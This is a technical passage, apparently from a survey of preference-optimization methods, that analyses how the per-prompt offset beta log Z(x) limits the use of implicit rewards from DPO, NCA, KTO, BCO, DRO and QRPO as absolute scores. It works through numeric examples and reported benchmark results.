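Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, tested the sampling estimate at scale. Their method, A*-PO, first draws 8 answers to each mathematics problem from the reference model, grades them 1 or 0, and estimates the offset. It then trains the policy on one new answer per problem at a time, with the loss

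`( implicit reward − [ r − estimated offset ] )²`

With an exact offset, this loss is zero for the optimal policy. But Brantley and colleagues use two values of beta, 0.5 for the offset and 0.001 for the implicit reward. With pass/fail rewards, the offset depends only on beta and the reference model's pass rate:

| Pass rate | Offset at beta 0.5 | Offset at beta 0.1 | Offset at beta 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
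| 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.314 | 0.993 |
| 10% | 0.247 | 0.770 | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.717 | 0.931 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.955 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

At a beta of 0.001, the true offset is close to 1 for any problem the reference model can solve at all. An estimate from 8 samples would be close to 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise. A beta of 0.5 gives a smoother number that 8 samples can estimate, but it is not the offset for the trained policy's scores.

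On a problem with a 50% pass rate, the target for a correct answer is 1 − 0.717, or 0.283. The normalization identity makes that target unreachable. If all correct answers have the same implicit reward, that reward can be at most 0.001 × log 2, or 0.0007. The estimated offset therefore works mainly as a baseline, which determines how strongly training reinforces an answer. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) shows that the A*-PO loss is a special case of a more general squared regression, with this offset as the baseline. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes another method, which replaces beta log Z(x) with the mean reward of a group of responses.

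A*-PO works well as a training method. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it on the MATH dataset scored 76.2% on the MATH500 test after 11.0 hours. PPO reached 74.4% and GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 73.2%, each in just over 20 hours. Brantley and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 1 to 32 with a 3-billion-parameter model. The regression loss kept falling with more samples, but test accuracy leveled off at 8 samples.

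Their theory assumes that the reference model has some minimum pass rate on every problem, and the bound on the policy's performance gets worse as that minimum falls. In one variant, they removed every problem for which all the samples were wrong. With 8 samples, this cut training time by 28% and gave slightly higher accuracy. However, a scoring system that must handle whatever users ask cannot skip these problems.

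*Whatever Remains Must Be True* also compared sample sizes in training and found no clear advantage for normalizers computed from 128 samples over ones computed from 4. Both comparisons measured how well the trained model solved problems, not whether scores became comparable across prompts.

A successor to A*-PO, described in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), makes the trained policy's scores harder to interpret. It estimates the offset from samples of a recent copy of the policy, uses that copy as the reference model, and replaces it at intervals. *KARL* (2026) uses this method to train large knowledge-search agents. If every round reached its optimum, then after three rounds the score computed against the original checkpoint would be three times the reward minus the sum of three different offsets. Recovering the reward would require either all three offsets or the last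 round's reference copy and offset.

### Learning the offset from the prompt

Sampling has to be repeated for every new prompt. A value function, which is a network that predicts the offset from the prompt alone, would avoid this. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains such a network alongside the policy. The network has three layers, takes the average of the language model's internal states over the prompt, and returns log Z(x). The combined loss is again a squared difference between the log-ratio and a reward minus the offset. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO.

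However, the learned Z is the offset of a normalized reward, not the raw one. Before training on a group of answers, FlowRL subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This removes most of the difference between problems the model usually solves and problems it rarely solves. FlowRL also divides the log-ratio by the length of the answer, so the resulting policy doesn't follow the usual formula for `pi*`.

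The network may not have learned much either. When Liu and colleagues replaced its output with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, average accuracy was 36.19%, compared with 35.61% for the learned network. They also found gradients above one million in 55 of FlowRL's 421 training steps. Their explanation is that the policy starts from a pretrained model and needs only small changes, while the new network has to learn a complicated function from scratch in a few hundred steps.

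This is evidence against training a value function that way, not against predicting offsets in general. Faye and colleagues likewise describe joint training of a policy and a value function as unstable in a method called DRO. Someone who only wants to interpret a finished policy can keep it frozen, collect graded responses to many prompts, compute r − implicit reward for each response, and train a network to predict that number from the prompt. The targets then stay fixed, and errors on held-out prompts show how well the predictions generalize to new prompts.

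### Calibrating on labelled data

If no numerical reward exists, people can label responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and a calibration curve can convert each score into the probability that the response is acceptable. A curve based only on the score corrects for the mean of the offset but not its spread, so the calibration also needs information about the prompt, such as its topic, its difficulty or a predicted offset.

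Estimating an offset for each broad category of prompt may also help. *CHARM* (2025) adjusts a reward model using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. It fits an offset between the scores of one model's answers and another's. Fitting this offset separately for six kinds of prompt, such as code generation and creative writing, improved accuracy on RM-Bench by 0.9 points over a single offset. CHARM corrects for a reward model's bias toward particular models, so this is only indirect evidence about prompt offsets.

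Comparing responses to different prompts gives more direct information about the missing offsets. For example, a judge's choice between an answer about eggs and an answer about Paris tells us something about the difference between the two prompts' offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) trained reward models on pairs chosen at random from the whole dataset, so the two responses usually came from different prompts. These models outperformed ones trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the same-prompt responses were very similar. The improvement may therefore come from more varied pairs rather than better estimates of the offsets.

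Linking n prompts takes at least n − 1 such comparisons, and far more if the judges are noisy. The comparisons still don't determine one constant shared by all prompts, so setting a fixed threshold would also require some answers labeled acceptable or unacceptable.

### The unmeasured spread of offsets

How much these corrections matter in practice depends on how much the offset varies across prompts. No published study appears to report the mean and spread of beta log Z(x) across prompts for a trained policy. For policies trained on preferences, part of the reason may be that the labels don't determine the reward's level on each prompt, so the offset has no definite value until someone chooses an outside reward.

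*InfAlign* (2024) provides the closest evidence. It used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses from the reference model for each of 10 random prompts, then compared each score with its rank among the 100. The relationship between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. The offset depends only on beta and on how rewards are distributed over the reference model's responses, so different distributions will usually produce different offsets. But *InfAlign* did not compute offsets, and ten prompts would be too few to estimate their spread well.

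The offsets could vary too little across prompts to matter, or enough to make the implicit rewards unreliable as absolute scores. By the same calculation as for log Z in language models, implicit rewards would misorder two answers to different prompts whose true rewards differ by 1 8% of the time if the offsets had a standard deviation of 0.5, and 36% of the time if it were 2. This assumes that offsets are unrelated to rewards. In practice, errors would probably be more frequent, because offsets tend to be high on the same easy prompts where rewards are high.

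The spread of offsets across prompts would be easiest to measure on tasks with automatic grading. With pass/fail rewards, one could estimate the reference model's pass rate on each prompt and calculate the offset from it. One could also grade several of the policy's responses to each prompt as a second check. If r − implicit reward varies as much among responses to one prompt as it does between prompts, the policy is far from optimal for that reward, and adding a single offset per prompt will not make its scores accurate.

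## Classification losses that score one response at a time

Instead of estimating the missing zero after training, one can choose a loss that depends on it. The DPO loss doesn't, because it contains only the difference between two implicit rewards. A binary loss classifies each response by itself as good or bad:

`good response:  −log sigmoid( score − z )`

`bad response:  −log sigmoid( z − score )`

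Here z is the *reference point*, the score at which the classifier gives both labels equal probability. If z is 0, a good response scores 1 and a bad one scores −1, then lowering both scores by 2 leaves the DPO loss at 0.127 but raises the sum of the two binary losses from 0.627 to 1.362. A binary loss therefore penalizes likelihood displacement, and a positive score should mean that a response resembles those labelled good, whereas after DPO it means only that training made the response more likely.

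However, the score is still a log-ratio between two normalized models, which limits what any such loss can achieve. Suppose people approve each answer to a question 90% of the time, and no answer is better than another. For the predicted probabilities to match this approval rate, every answer would have to score log 9, or 2.20, above z. If z is 0, no policy can do this, because it would have to make every possible answer more likely. Treating the answers equally means leaving every score at 0, which corresponds to a predicted 50% chance of approval. Moving z to −2.20 would correct this prompt but give the wrong probability on a prompt where people approve each answer half the time. The right z therefore differs from prompt to prompt, as the prompt offset does.

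### InfoNCA and NCA

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes a ranking loss and a binary loss for data in which each prompt has K responses with numerical ratings. It uses two constants, alpha and beta, where DPO has one. Alpha sets how strongly the ratings r affect the optimal policy, which is proportional to pi_ref × exp(r / alpha). Z(x) is then the average of exp(r / alpha) over the reference model's responses. Beta only scales the log-ratio to give the implicit reward s.

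The ranking loss, InfoNCA, asks which of the K responses came from the optimal policy if the others came from the reference model. The probability that it is response i is

`w_i = exp( r_i / alpha ) / sum over j of exp( r_j / alpha )`

Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. Training fits the implicit rewards to these probabilities:

`InfoNCA loss = −sum over i of  w_i × log( exp(s_i) / sum over j of exp(s_j) )`

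With ratings of 2, 1 and 0 and an alpha of 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As alpha approaches zero, all the weight goes to the top-rated response, and with two responses the formula becomes the DPO loss. The optimum is s = r / alpha + C(x), where C(x) can be any function of the prompt.

The binary loss, NCA, considers a single response that is equally likely to have come from the optimal policy or the reference model. The probability that it came from the optimal policy is

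`sigmoid( r / alpha − log Z(x) )`

Z(x) no longer cancels because there is no second response to compare with. The loss sets sigmoid(s) against this probability:

`NCA loss = −sum over i of  [ w_i × log sigmoid(s_i) + (1/K) × log sigmoid(−s_i) ]`

The first term raises each score in proportion to its weight, and the second lowers all K scores equally. At the start of training, when every score is 0, a response's score rises if its weight is above 1/K. For a preference pair, the loss is

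`−log sigmoid(s_chosen) − ½ log sigmoid(−s_chosen) − ½ log sigmoid(−s_rejected)`

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the optimum is s = r / alpha − log Z(x), so NCA replaces the arbitrary C(x) with a definite value. But log Z(x) is the prompt offset in units of alpha, so a perfectly trained NCA policy with alpha and beta both 1 would still wrongly rank "About ten minutes" above a plain "Paris".

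NCA has a practical advantage over DPO because it acts directly on the likelihood of each response in the data, which can drift under DPO. Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of preferred responses fell during DPO and rose during NCA. They trained models with each method on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, and tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Mixtral 8x7B averaged 56.3% before preference training, 50.1% after DPO and 57.9% after NCA. On the arithmetic word problems of SVAMP, the scores were 85.9%, 67.3% and 86.8%. The smaller Mistral 7B's average rose from 24.5% to 25.5% with DPO and to 35.7% with NCA, though NCA slightly lowered its score on two of the eight benchmarks.

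Chen and colleagues suggest that NCA does better here because the preferred response in a reasoning dataset is often the correct answer, so lowering its probability hurts performance. These benchmarks evaluate the text that the policies write, so they don't test the zero point of the policies' scores.

### A normalization condition that fails when beta is below 1

In NCA's theory, the policy is pi_ref × exp(s), which is a probability distribution only if exp(s) averages 1 over the reference model's responses. But the code computes s as beta times the log-ratio, so, by the normalization identity, exp(s / beta) averages 1 instead. The two conditions are the same when beta is 1, but Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for UltraInteract and a default of 0.01 for UltraFeedback.

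The size of the discrepancy follows from the definition of the score, although the paper doesn't calculate it:

`average of exp(s)  =  sum over y of  pi(y|x)^beta × pi_ref(y|x)^(1 − beta)  =  exp( −(1 − beta) × D_beta( pi || pi_ref ) )`

D_beta is the Rényi divergence of order beta, which approaches the KL divergence as beta approaches 1. It is zero only when the two models agree, so for any beta between 0 and 1, the average is below 1 whenever the policy differs from the reference model.

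For example, suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and beta is 0.1. The average of exp(s) is 0.956. For long responses, the average can fall much further below 1. If the log-ratios are normally distributed and the KL divergence is 20, the average is 0.165 at a beta of 0.1. At a beta of 0.01 it is 0.82, but only because such a small beta brings all the scores close to zero.

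The failed condition also makes the stated optimum unattainable. Suppose the optimal policy in the two-answer example gives the good answer a probability of 0.9 and the bad one 0.1. The stated optimum is then a score of log 1.8, or 0.588, for the good answer and log 0.2, or −1.609, for the bad one. With a beta of 1, the optimal policy has these scores. With a beta of 0.1, a score of 0.588 would require the good answer to be 357 times as likely as under the reference model. That is impossible because the reference model already gives it a probability of 0.5, so its score can't exceed 0.1 × log 2, or 0.069.

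The bad answer's score has no such limit, and minimizing the loss brings it to about −1.609. At that score, the policy gives the bad answer a probability of 5 × 10^-8 instead of 10%. Both scores have the right sign, but the good answer's score is far too small and the policy is much more extreme than the intended optimum. This happens even when Z(x) is exact.

### Zero relative to the listed responses

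In practice NCA doesn't use the exact Z(x) either, and Chen and colleagues estimate it from the K rated responses, where K is at most four. Various language models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so they are not samples from the reference model. Increasing K from 2 to 4 raised the average score across two benchmarks and both losses from 81.9 to 83.5.

The estimate determines what the zero means. If the policy could set each score separately, the NCA loss would be lowest at

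`s_i = log( K × w_i )`

The weights depend only on differences between ratings, so they discard the absolute information in the ratings. If all four responses to a prompt have the same rating, each has a weight of 1/4 and a target score of 0, whether that rating is 9 or 2.

With preference pairs, NCA's loss gives the chosen response a target score of log 2 (0.693) on every prompt and pushes the rejected response's score down without limit. At a beta of 0.1, the chosen response reaches this target when it is 1,024 times as likely as under the reference model. The target is the same whether the chosen response is an excellent answer that beat a good one or a poor answer that beat a worse one. NCA therefore sets its zero separately for each prompt, and a positive score means a response is better than the alternatives listed for that prompt.

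If there is only one response, its weight is 1 and its target is log 1 = 0, whether it is good or bad. This fits the remark by Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, that NCA is incompatible with binary feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### KTO

Binary feedback needs a reference point from somewhere other than competing responses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, take the idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The loss for a desirable response is

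`lambda × [ 1 − sigmoid( beta × ( log-ratio − z0 ) ) ]`

For an undesirable response, the sign inside the sigmoid is reversed. The weight lambda can differ between the two classes, for instance to make up for a shortage of desirable examples. In the theory, z0 is the prompt's KL(pi || pi_ref), the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses.

For an optimal policy, subtracting that average has a simple result:

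`implicit reward − beta × KL( pi* || pi_ref )  =  r(x,y) − average reward of the policy's responses`

The prompt offset is gone, but the score now depends on the policy's average reward, which also varies between prompts. On the egg question, the optimal policy's average reward is 1.375, so "About ten minutes" scores 0.625. On the Paris question, the average is 2.864, so "Paris" scores 0.136. Even with the exact z0 for every prompt, the two answers would still be in the wrong order.

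KTO estimates z0 from a microbatch, a small group of examples processed together, because computing it exactly would require sampling from the policy during training, which is slow. It pairs each prompt with the response to another prompt in the group, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, replaces a negative average with 0, and uses the result for every example in the group. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched responses because people often chose them as very good or very bad examples, which gives them unusually large scores. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

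The reference point is therefore set per microbatch, so the same response can be compared with a different reference point each time it appears. If developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on the desirable responses, the estimate quickly approaches 0, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest fixing it at 0. All prompts then share the same zero point, where the policy and the reference model give a response equal probability.

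KTO can beat DPO as a training method. The supervised version of Zephyr-β scored 40.0% on the GSM8K mathematics test after DPO training on UltraFeedback and 53.5% after KTO. Removing the reference point z0 lowered the KTO score to 49.5%, so z0 evidently helps training, even in its rough form.

At the optimum of the KTO loss, a response's score shows which label is more common but not by how much, so a sigmoid of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of approval. Suppose 60% of people would approve a response, approvals and disapprovals have equal weight, and nothing else limits the score. Each approval then pushes the sigmoid up as strongly as each disapproval pushes it down, and approvals are more common, so the average loss keeps falling as the sigmoid approaches 1. If 40% would approve, the sigmoid goes to 0. Unequal weights move the approval rate at which the optimum switches from 0 to 1.

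The logarithmic loss, −log sigmoid, would be lowest at 0.6 in this example. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues tried it with KTO's reference point, the GSM8K score fell by 11.0 points. They argue that the original shape helps because it gives almost no weight to examples that are very hard for the policy, some of which are mislabeled.

They also prove that adding a prompt-dependent amount to the reward, with z0 held fixed, changes the values that KTO maximizes. KTO's loss therefore depends on the reward's level for each prompt, unlike DPO's, although a policy cannot represent such a shift.

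### Binary classifier optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the logarithmic form throughout. Their method, BCO, starts from an inequality between the two kinds of loss:

`−log sigmoid( s_chosen − s_rejected )  <  −log sigmoid( s_chosen ) − log sigmoid( −s_rejected )`

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the binary loss with z at 0. Lowering the right side therefore lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss, even though each term contains only one response. The inequality still holds if z is any other number, and Jung and colleagues show that the difference between the losses is governed by

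`exp( −( s_chosen − z ) ) + exp( s_rejected − z )`

This is smallest when z is midway between the two scores. With unpaired data there is no midpoint for each prompt, so BCO sets z halfway between the average score of all thumbs-up responses and the average score of all thumbs-down responses. A moving average keeps z stable during training. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes the reference point as the main difference between BCO and KTO.

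BCO's moving reference point, z, partly removes the constraint that a binary loss places on absolute scores. In the first example, scores of 1 and −1 fell to −1 and −3, and the binary loss rose to 1.362. If every pair in the dataset moved this way, BCO would move z to −2 and the loss would return to 0.627. A fall shared by the whole dataset therefore doesn't increase the loss once z has adjusted. Because the loss depends on a response's implicit reward relative to z, a good response can have a negative reward. The loss still penalizes levels that vary between prompts, because all prompts share the same z.

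Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data also tend to come from different prompts. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so most thumbs-up responses are to writing prompts and most thumbs-down responses are to coding prompts. They train a small classifier to estimate the ratio of each prompt's frequency in the thumbs-up data to its frequency in the thumbs-down data, and weight each thumbs-down example by that ratio.

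Both corrections raised the win rate. A 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model trained with the plain binary loss won 12.18% of comparisons against GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge. Shifting the reference point raised this to 13.75%, prompt weighting alone to 14.84%, and both together to 16.16%. On Anthropic's preference data, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement in win rate, while the binary loss with a shifted reference point roughly matched DPO. In the KTO ablation, by contrast, the logarithmic form did worse, but the two groups used different reference points, models and tests.

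### The approval rate as an offset

Prompt weighting removes information that an absolute score needs. If the policy could fit the weighted loss exactly, then for each response

`score − z = log( share among approved responses to the prompt / share among disapproved ones )`

An answer that is twice as common among approved responses as among disapproved ones scores log 2 above z on any prompt. But the chance that people approve it is 95% on a writing prompt where they approve 90% of responses, and 18% on a coding prompt where they approve 10%. Telling these cases apart requires adding back the prompt's log-odds of approval, which the weighting removed.

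*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) makes the role of the approval rate explicit. It also uses unpaired good and bad responses, but its target policy is the distribution of approved responses, and it needs no Bradley-Terry model. If the reference model produced the rated responses, Bayes' rule gives

`pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x)  =  P( approved | x,y ) / P( approved | x )`

for a policy that reaches this target. The logarithm of the prompt's approval rate is then exactly what the log-ratio lacks. An answer that everyone approves has a ratio of 1.11 on a prompt with a 90% approval rate, and of 100 on a prompt with a 1% approval rate. Multiplying each ratio by its approval rate gives 1 in both cases, as it should. Someone who can estimate the reference model's approval rate on a prompt can therefore turn the ratio into a probability, at least in theory.

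The method learns through the ratio between disapproved and approved responses, which has no upper limit when a response is common in one group and absent from the other. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) attributes unstable training to this and uses a bounded ratio instead.

The losses that set a zero differ in how widely it applies:

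| Loss | What sets the zero | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and InfoNCA | Nothing in the loss | Nowhere |
| NCA | The other rated responses | One prompt |
| KTO | Mismatched prompts and responses | One microbatch |
| KTO with z0 fixed at 0 | Equal probability under both models | All prompts |
| BCO | Moving average of good and bad scores | All prompts |

Anyone using a BCO policy as a classifier also needs the final value of z, which is not part of the model's weights. KTO with an estimated z0 has no single final value, only the estimate from the last microbatch.

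### Tests of the sign and of calibration

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured the sign of the implicit reward directly in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*. They fine-tuned CosyVoice, a language model that generates speech as a series of tokens, using recordings of human readers as the preferred responses and the model's own output as the rejected ones. With a beta of 0.1, 96.0% of the recordings had a positive implicit reward after NCA, and none did after DPO. Both methods lowered the likelihood of at least 99.9% of the model's original outputs. A threshold at zero would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly after NCA, but would have rejected almost everything after DPO.

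But the groups differed more in source than in quality. On test sentences, speech-recognition software got slightly fewer words wrong in the human recordings (3.40%) than in the original model's speech (3.87%), while an automatic predictor of perceived quality scored the model's speech higher (4.48 versus 4.15). So the sign mostly indicates whether speech resembles a human recording, which is the distinction in the training labels.

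The sign of the reward was also a poor indicator of how well training worked. When Vu and colleagues replaced the human recordings with speech from a stronger synthesizer, DPO still lowered the average likelihood of the preferred speech, while NCA raised it. The DPO model's word error rate nevertheless fell to 3.27%, compared with 3.62% for NCA. But NCA was much less sensitive to beta. With human recordings and a beta of 0.01, DPO's error rate rose to 29.78%, while NCA's was 3.67%.

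Calibration is a stricter requirement than a correct sign, and scores used across prompts must be calibrated on easy and hard prompts separately. Few published tests of this exist for NCA, KTO or BCO. The closest evidence is from *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared DPO with log-ratio models trained by cross-entropy on correct and incorrect solutions. The cross-entropy versions of three of the four models tested were slightly worse than the DPO versions at locating errors in mathematical reasoning, and the fourth was slightly better. These results show no general advantage from training on absolute labels, though they measure error detection rather than calibration.

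Gao and colleagues call their improved model's output a success score "rather than a strictly calibrated probability". When they update that model during reinforcement learning, they add the log-odds of the policy's success rate on each problem before applying the sigmoid. This gives each problem its own reference point but requires several graded attempts per problem.

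## Regression targets and penalties that fix the offset

If every response in the training data has a numerical reward, a loss can fit the response's implicit reward to a target number instead of classifying the response as good or bad. For an optimal policy, the implicit reward equals the reward minus the prompt offset. A*-PO estimates the offset from fresh samples, then fits the implicit reward to this difference with a squared-error loss. Methods that train only on stored feedback can learn the offset, compute it from the stored responses, or change the reward so that the offset is known in advance. Preference pairs don't include numerical rewards, so methods that train on them limit how far the labelled responses can move from their reference probabilities.

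### A value function for stored feedback

*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the offset in that squared error with V(x), the output of a second network trained together with the policy. Its method, direct reward optimization (DRO), needs only a prompt, one response and a reward, which can be as simple as 1 for a thumbs-up.

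Richemond and colleagues prove that the loss has a single optimum, the optimal policy together with the true offset, if the dataset contains every response that the reference model can produce. Raising V(x) by 1 would leave the loss unchanged if every implicit reward fell by 1, but the policy can't lower them all at once because its probabilities must sum to 1.

No real dataset contains every possible response. Suppose the data for the egg question include "About ten minutes" and "It depends on the egg" but not "Two minutes", and beta is 1. The loss is zero both at the true offset, V = 1.143, and at V = 2. At V = 2, the two graded answers have implicit rewards of 0 and −1 and a combined probability of 38%. The other 62% goes to "Two minutes", the worst answer, which has the highest implicit reward, 0.72. Any V above about 1.04 fits the data equally well. Likelihood displacement is therefore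 possible even with absolute rewards, although a value network that must fit many prompts at once is more constrained than V is in this example.

An error in V(x) can distort the gaps between scores for the same prompt, as well as their overall level. If V(x) is wrong and stays fixed, the policy can't reach all its targets. Richemond and colleagues show that the resulting error in a response's score is a constant shared by the whole prompt plus a term proportional to the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability in the dataset. This ratio differs between responses, so the error does too.

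The DRO experiments used UltraFeedback and two T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. With PaLM 2 as judge, DRO's responses beat KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one, even though only KTO had its beta tuned. Using one value for a whole batch instead of separate values reduced the smaller model's win rate over its starting checkpoint from 76.6% to 72.1%, which suggests that variation in the offset matters for training.

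In DRO, the policy's implicit reward plus the value network's V(x) estimates r(x,y) itself, so getting absolute scores from a DRO policy requires keeping the value network. Richemond and colleagues shifted and scaled the rewards once for the whole dataset, which preserves differences between prompts. The published tests compare generated text and don't measure how accurate the sum of implicit reward and V(x) is.

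### Normalizing over the logged responses

Faye and colleagues' method, reward partitioning, replaces the value network with a sum over the logged responses to each prompt. The target probability of a logged response is pi_ref(y|x) × exp(r / beta) divided by this sum. For long responses, the sum is far smaller than Z(x), so the targets are much larger than they would be if divided by Z(x). They add up to 1 over the logged responses alone, which leaves no probability for any other response.

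If four logged responses have equal rewards and each is 200 tokens long, with every token at a probability of 0.5, then each response's target probability is 25%, up from 6 × 10^-61. That is a log-ratio of 137. Faye and colleagues set beta to 1 and scale the rewards to a variance of 1, so rewards usually change these log-ratio targets by only a few units. Nearly all of each target is therefore an increase shared by good and bad responses. With only one logged response, the reward cancels out and the target probability is always 1.

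The reported results are hard to reconcile with this formula. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so keeping a quarter of them leaves one, and the rewards should then have no effect on training. Yet a Mistral 7B policy trained this way still won 85.1% of comparisons with a supervised baseline, as judged by GPT-4o, against 88.6% when trained on all the responses. Removing the normalizer gave 86.7%. Either the code differs from the printed formula or these win rates depend little on the offset. Faye and colleagues report smoother training than with DRO. With DRO, the KL divergence from the reference model kept growing on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

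### Quantile rewards

Matrenok and colleagues' method, QRPO, avoids the need to estimate the offset by replacing each reward with a *quantile*, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that have an equal or lower reward. A response with a quantile of 0.9 has a reward at least as high as 90% of the reference model's responses.

Suppose someone draws a response from the reference model and computes its quantile. If ties are rare enough to ignore, the quantile is at most 0.3 in 30% of draws, because those are the draws from the lowest 30% of responses. The same reasoning applies to every other cutoff, so the quantile is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however the original rewards were distributed. Z(x) is the average of exp(quantile / beta) over the reference model's responses, which is now a simple integral:

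`Z  =  integral from 0 to 1 of exp( t / beta ) dt  =  beta × ( exp( 1 / beta ) − 1 )`

The formula for Z no longer includes the prompt. At a beta of 0.1, Z is 2,203 and the offset is 0.770 on every prompt. An optimal policy's implicit reward is therefore the quantile minus 0.770, and adding 0.770 back recovers the quantile.

The zero point also separates the responses that training should make more likely from those it should make less likely. At this beta, the top 23% of the reference model's responses fall above it. The best response scores 0.230, which means it becomes ten times as likely. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only 1.3 nats, so the sampling test of the normalization identity becomes practical. With a thousand reference responses, its standard error would be about 0.06.

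The method replaces error in the offset with error in the estimated quantile. With n reference responses, the standard error of that estimate is at most 0.5 / √n, or 0.16 for ten responses, and it doesn't grow as beta shrinks. Matrenok and colleagues often used fewer than ten. Their best models used three reference responses per prompt on UltraFeedback and only one on Magpie-Air, which limits the estimated quantile to 0 or 1. Such rough targets can still work because regression averages over many examples, provided the policy generalizes between them.

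#### Results in chat and coding

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, which fits the difference between two implicit rewards to the difference between two numerical rewards. They trained 225 models with each method. All the chat runs used the same explicit reward model, ArmoRM, for their training signal. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

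| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Tülu 3, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B Tülu 3, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of test cases passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2%, REBEL 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%, from a starting point of 20.9%.

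For the Llama policies trained on Magpie-Air, implicit rewards rose with response length after DPO and SimPO but not after QRPO or REBEL. The reward model, ArmoRM, was trained to resist length bias, so Matrenok and colleagues suspect that converting its rewards into preference pairs reintroduces the bias.

The predicted zero point was also checked on a dataset of preference pairs, where the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At a beta of 0.1, the predicted zero is at 0.77, between the two averages. The average log-ratio of the chosen responses became positive after an initial dip, while that of the rejected ones became negative. At a beta of 0.01, the predicted zero is at 0.95, above both averages, and both average log-ratios fell. So the average signs agree with the theory, but this doesn't test whether individual scores match their quantiles.

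However, the best chat results came at a beta of 0.0003, where the zero is at a quantile of 0.998. The probability of a median response would have to fall by a factor of e^1,659 to reach its target. No practical training run gets near that, so the score of such a policy can't be read as a quantile. Matrenok and colleagues consider very small betas unsuitable for training on many tasks at once, because the model's generalization determines where the probability taken from training responses goes. They saw runs with these betas improve quickly and then degrade sharply.

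#### Grading on a curve

A quantile has the same definition on every prompt, but it measures how a response compares with the reference model's answers to the same prompt, like grading on a curve. "It depends on the egg" has a reward of 1 and a quantile of 0.8, because the reference model does no better 80% of the time. "Paris, I think" has a reward of 2 and a quantile of 0.3, because the reference model usually gives a better answer. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the vague answer and block the correct one, the same mistake as before.

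Ties make this worse. If a reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a wrong answer has a quantile of 0.999. Ties also make the offset vary between prompts again, because the quantiles are no longer uniformly distributed. At a beta of 0.1, the offset is 0.999 for this problem and 0.931 for one with a 50% pass rate. For rewards with only a few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues estimate how often each value occurs on each prompt and compute Z(x) from those frequencies.

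Quantile gaps also differ from reward gaps. If rewards are normally distributed, moving from the mean to one standard deviation above it raises the quantile by 0.34, while moving from two to three standard deviations above the mean raises it by only 0.02.

Applying a further function to the quantile can reshape the reward while keeping Z computable. For example, the function can give the rewards on each prompt a normal distribution with a chosen mean μ and standard deviation σ, which makes the offset μ + σ² / (2 × beta). Using each prompt's own estimated mean and standard deviation could restore the differences in reward level between prompts that quantiles remove. But the result would depend heavily on those estimates and on the choice of a normal distribution. At a beta of 0.1, raising σ from 1 to 1.1 raises the offset by 1.05.

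### Targets and anchors for preference pairs

Preference pairs don't include rewards, so a regression needs invented targets. *Cal-DPO* (2024) adds regression terms to DPO that pull the implicit rewards toward fixed targets. If the targets were 0.5 for every chosen response and −0.5 for every rejected one, the loss would penalize likelihood displacement. But the targets would be the same on every prompt, as with NCA, regardless of how good the answers were. The policy would also be unable to reach some targets for answers that the reference model already gives often.

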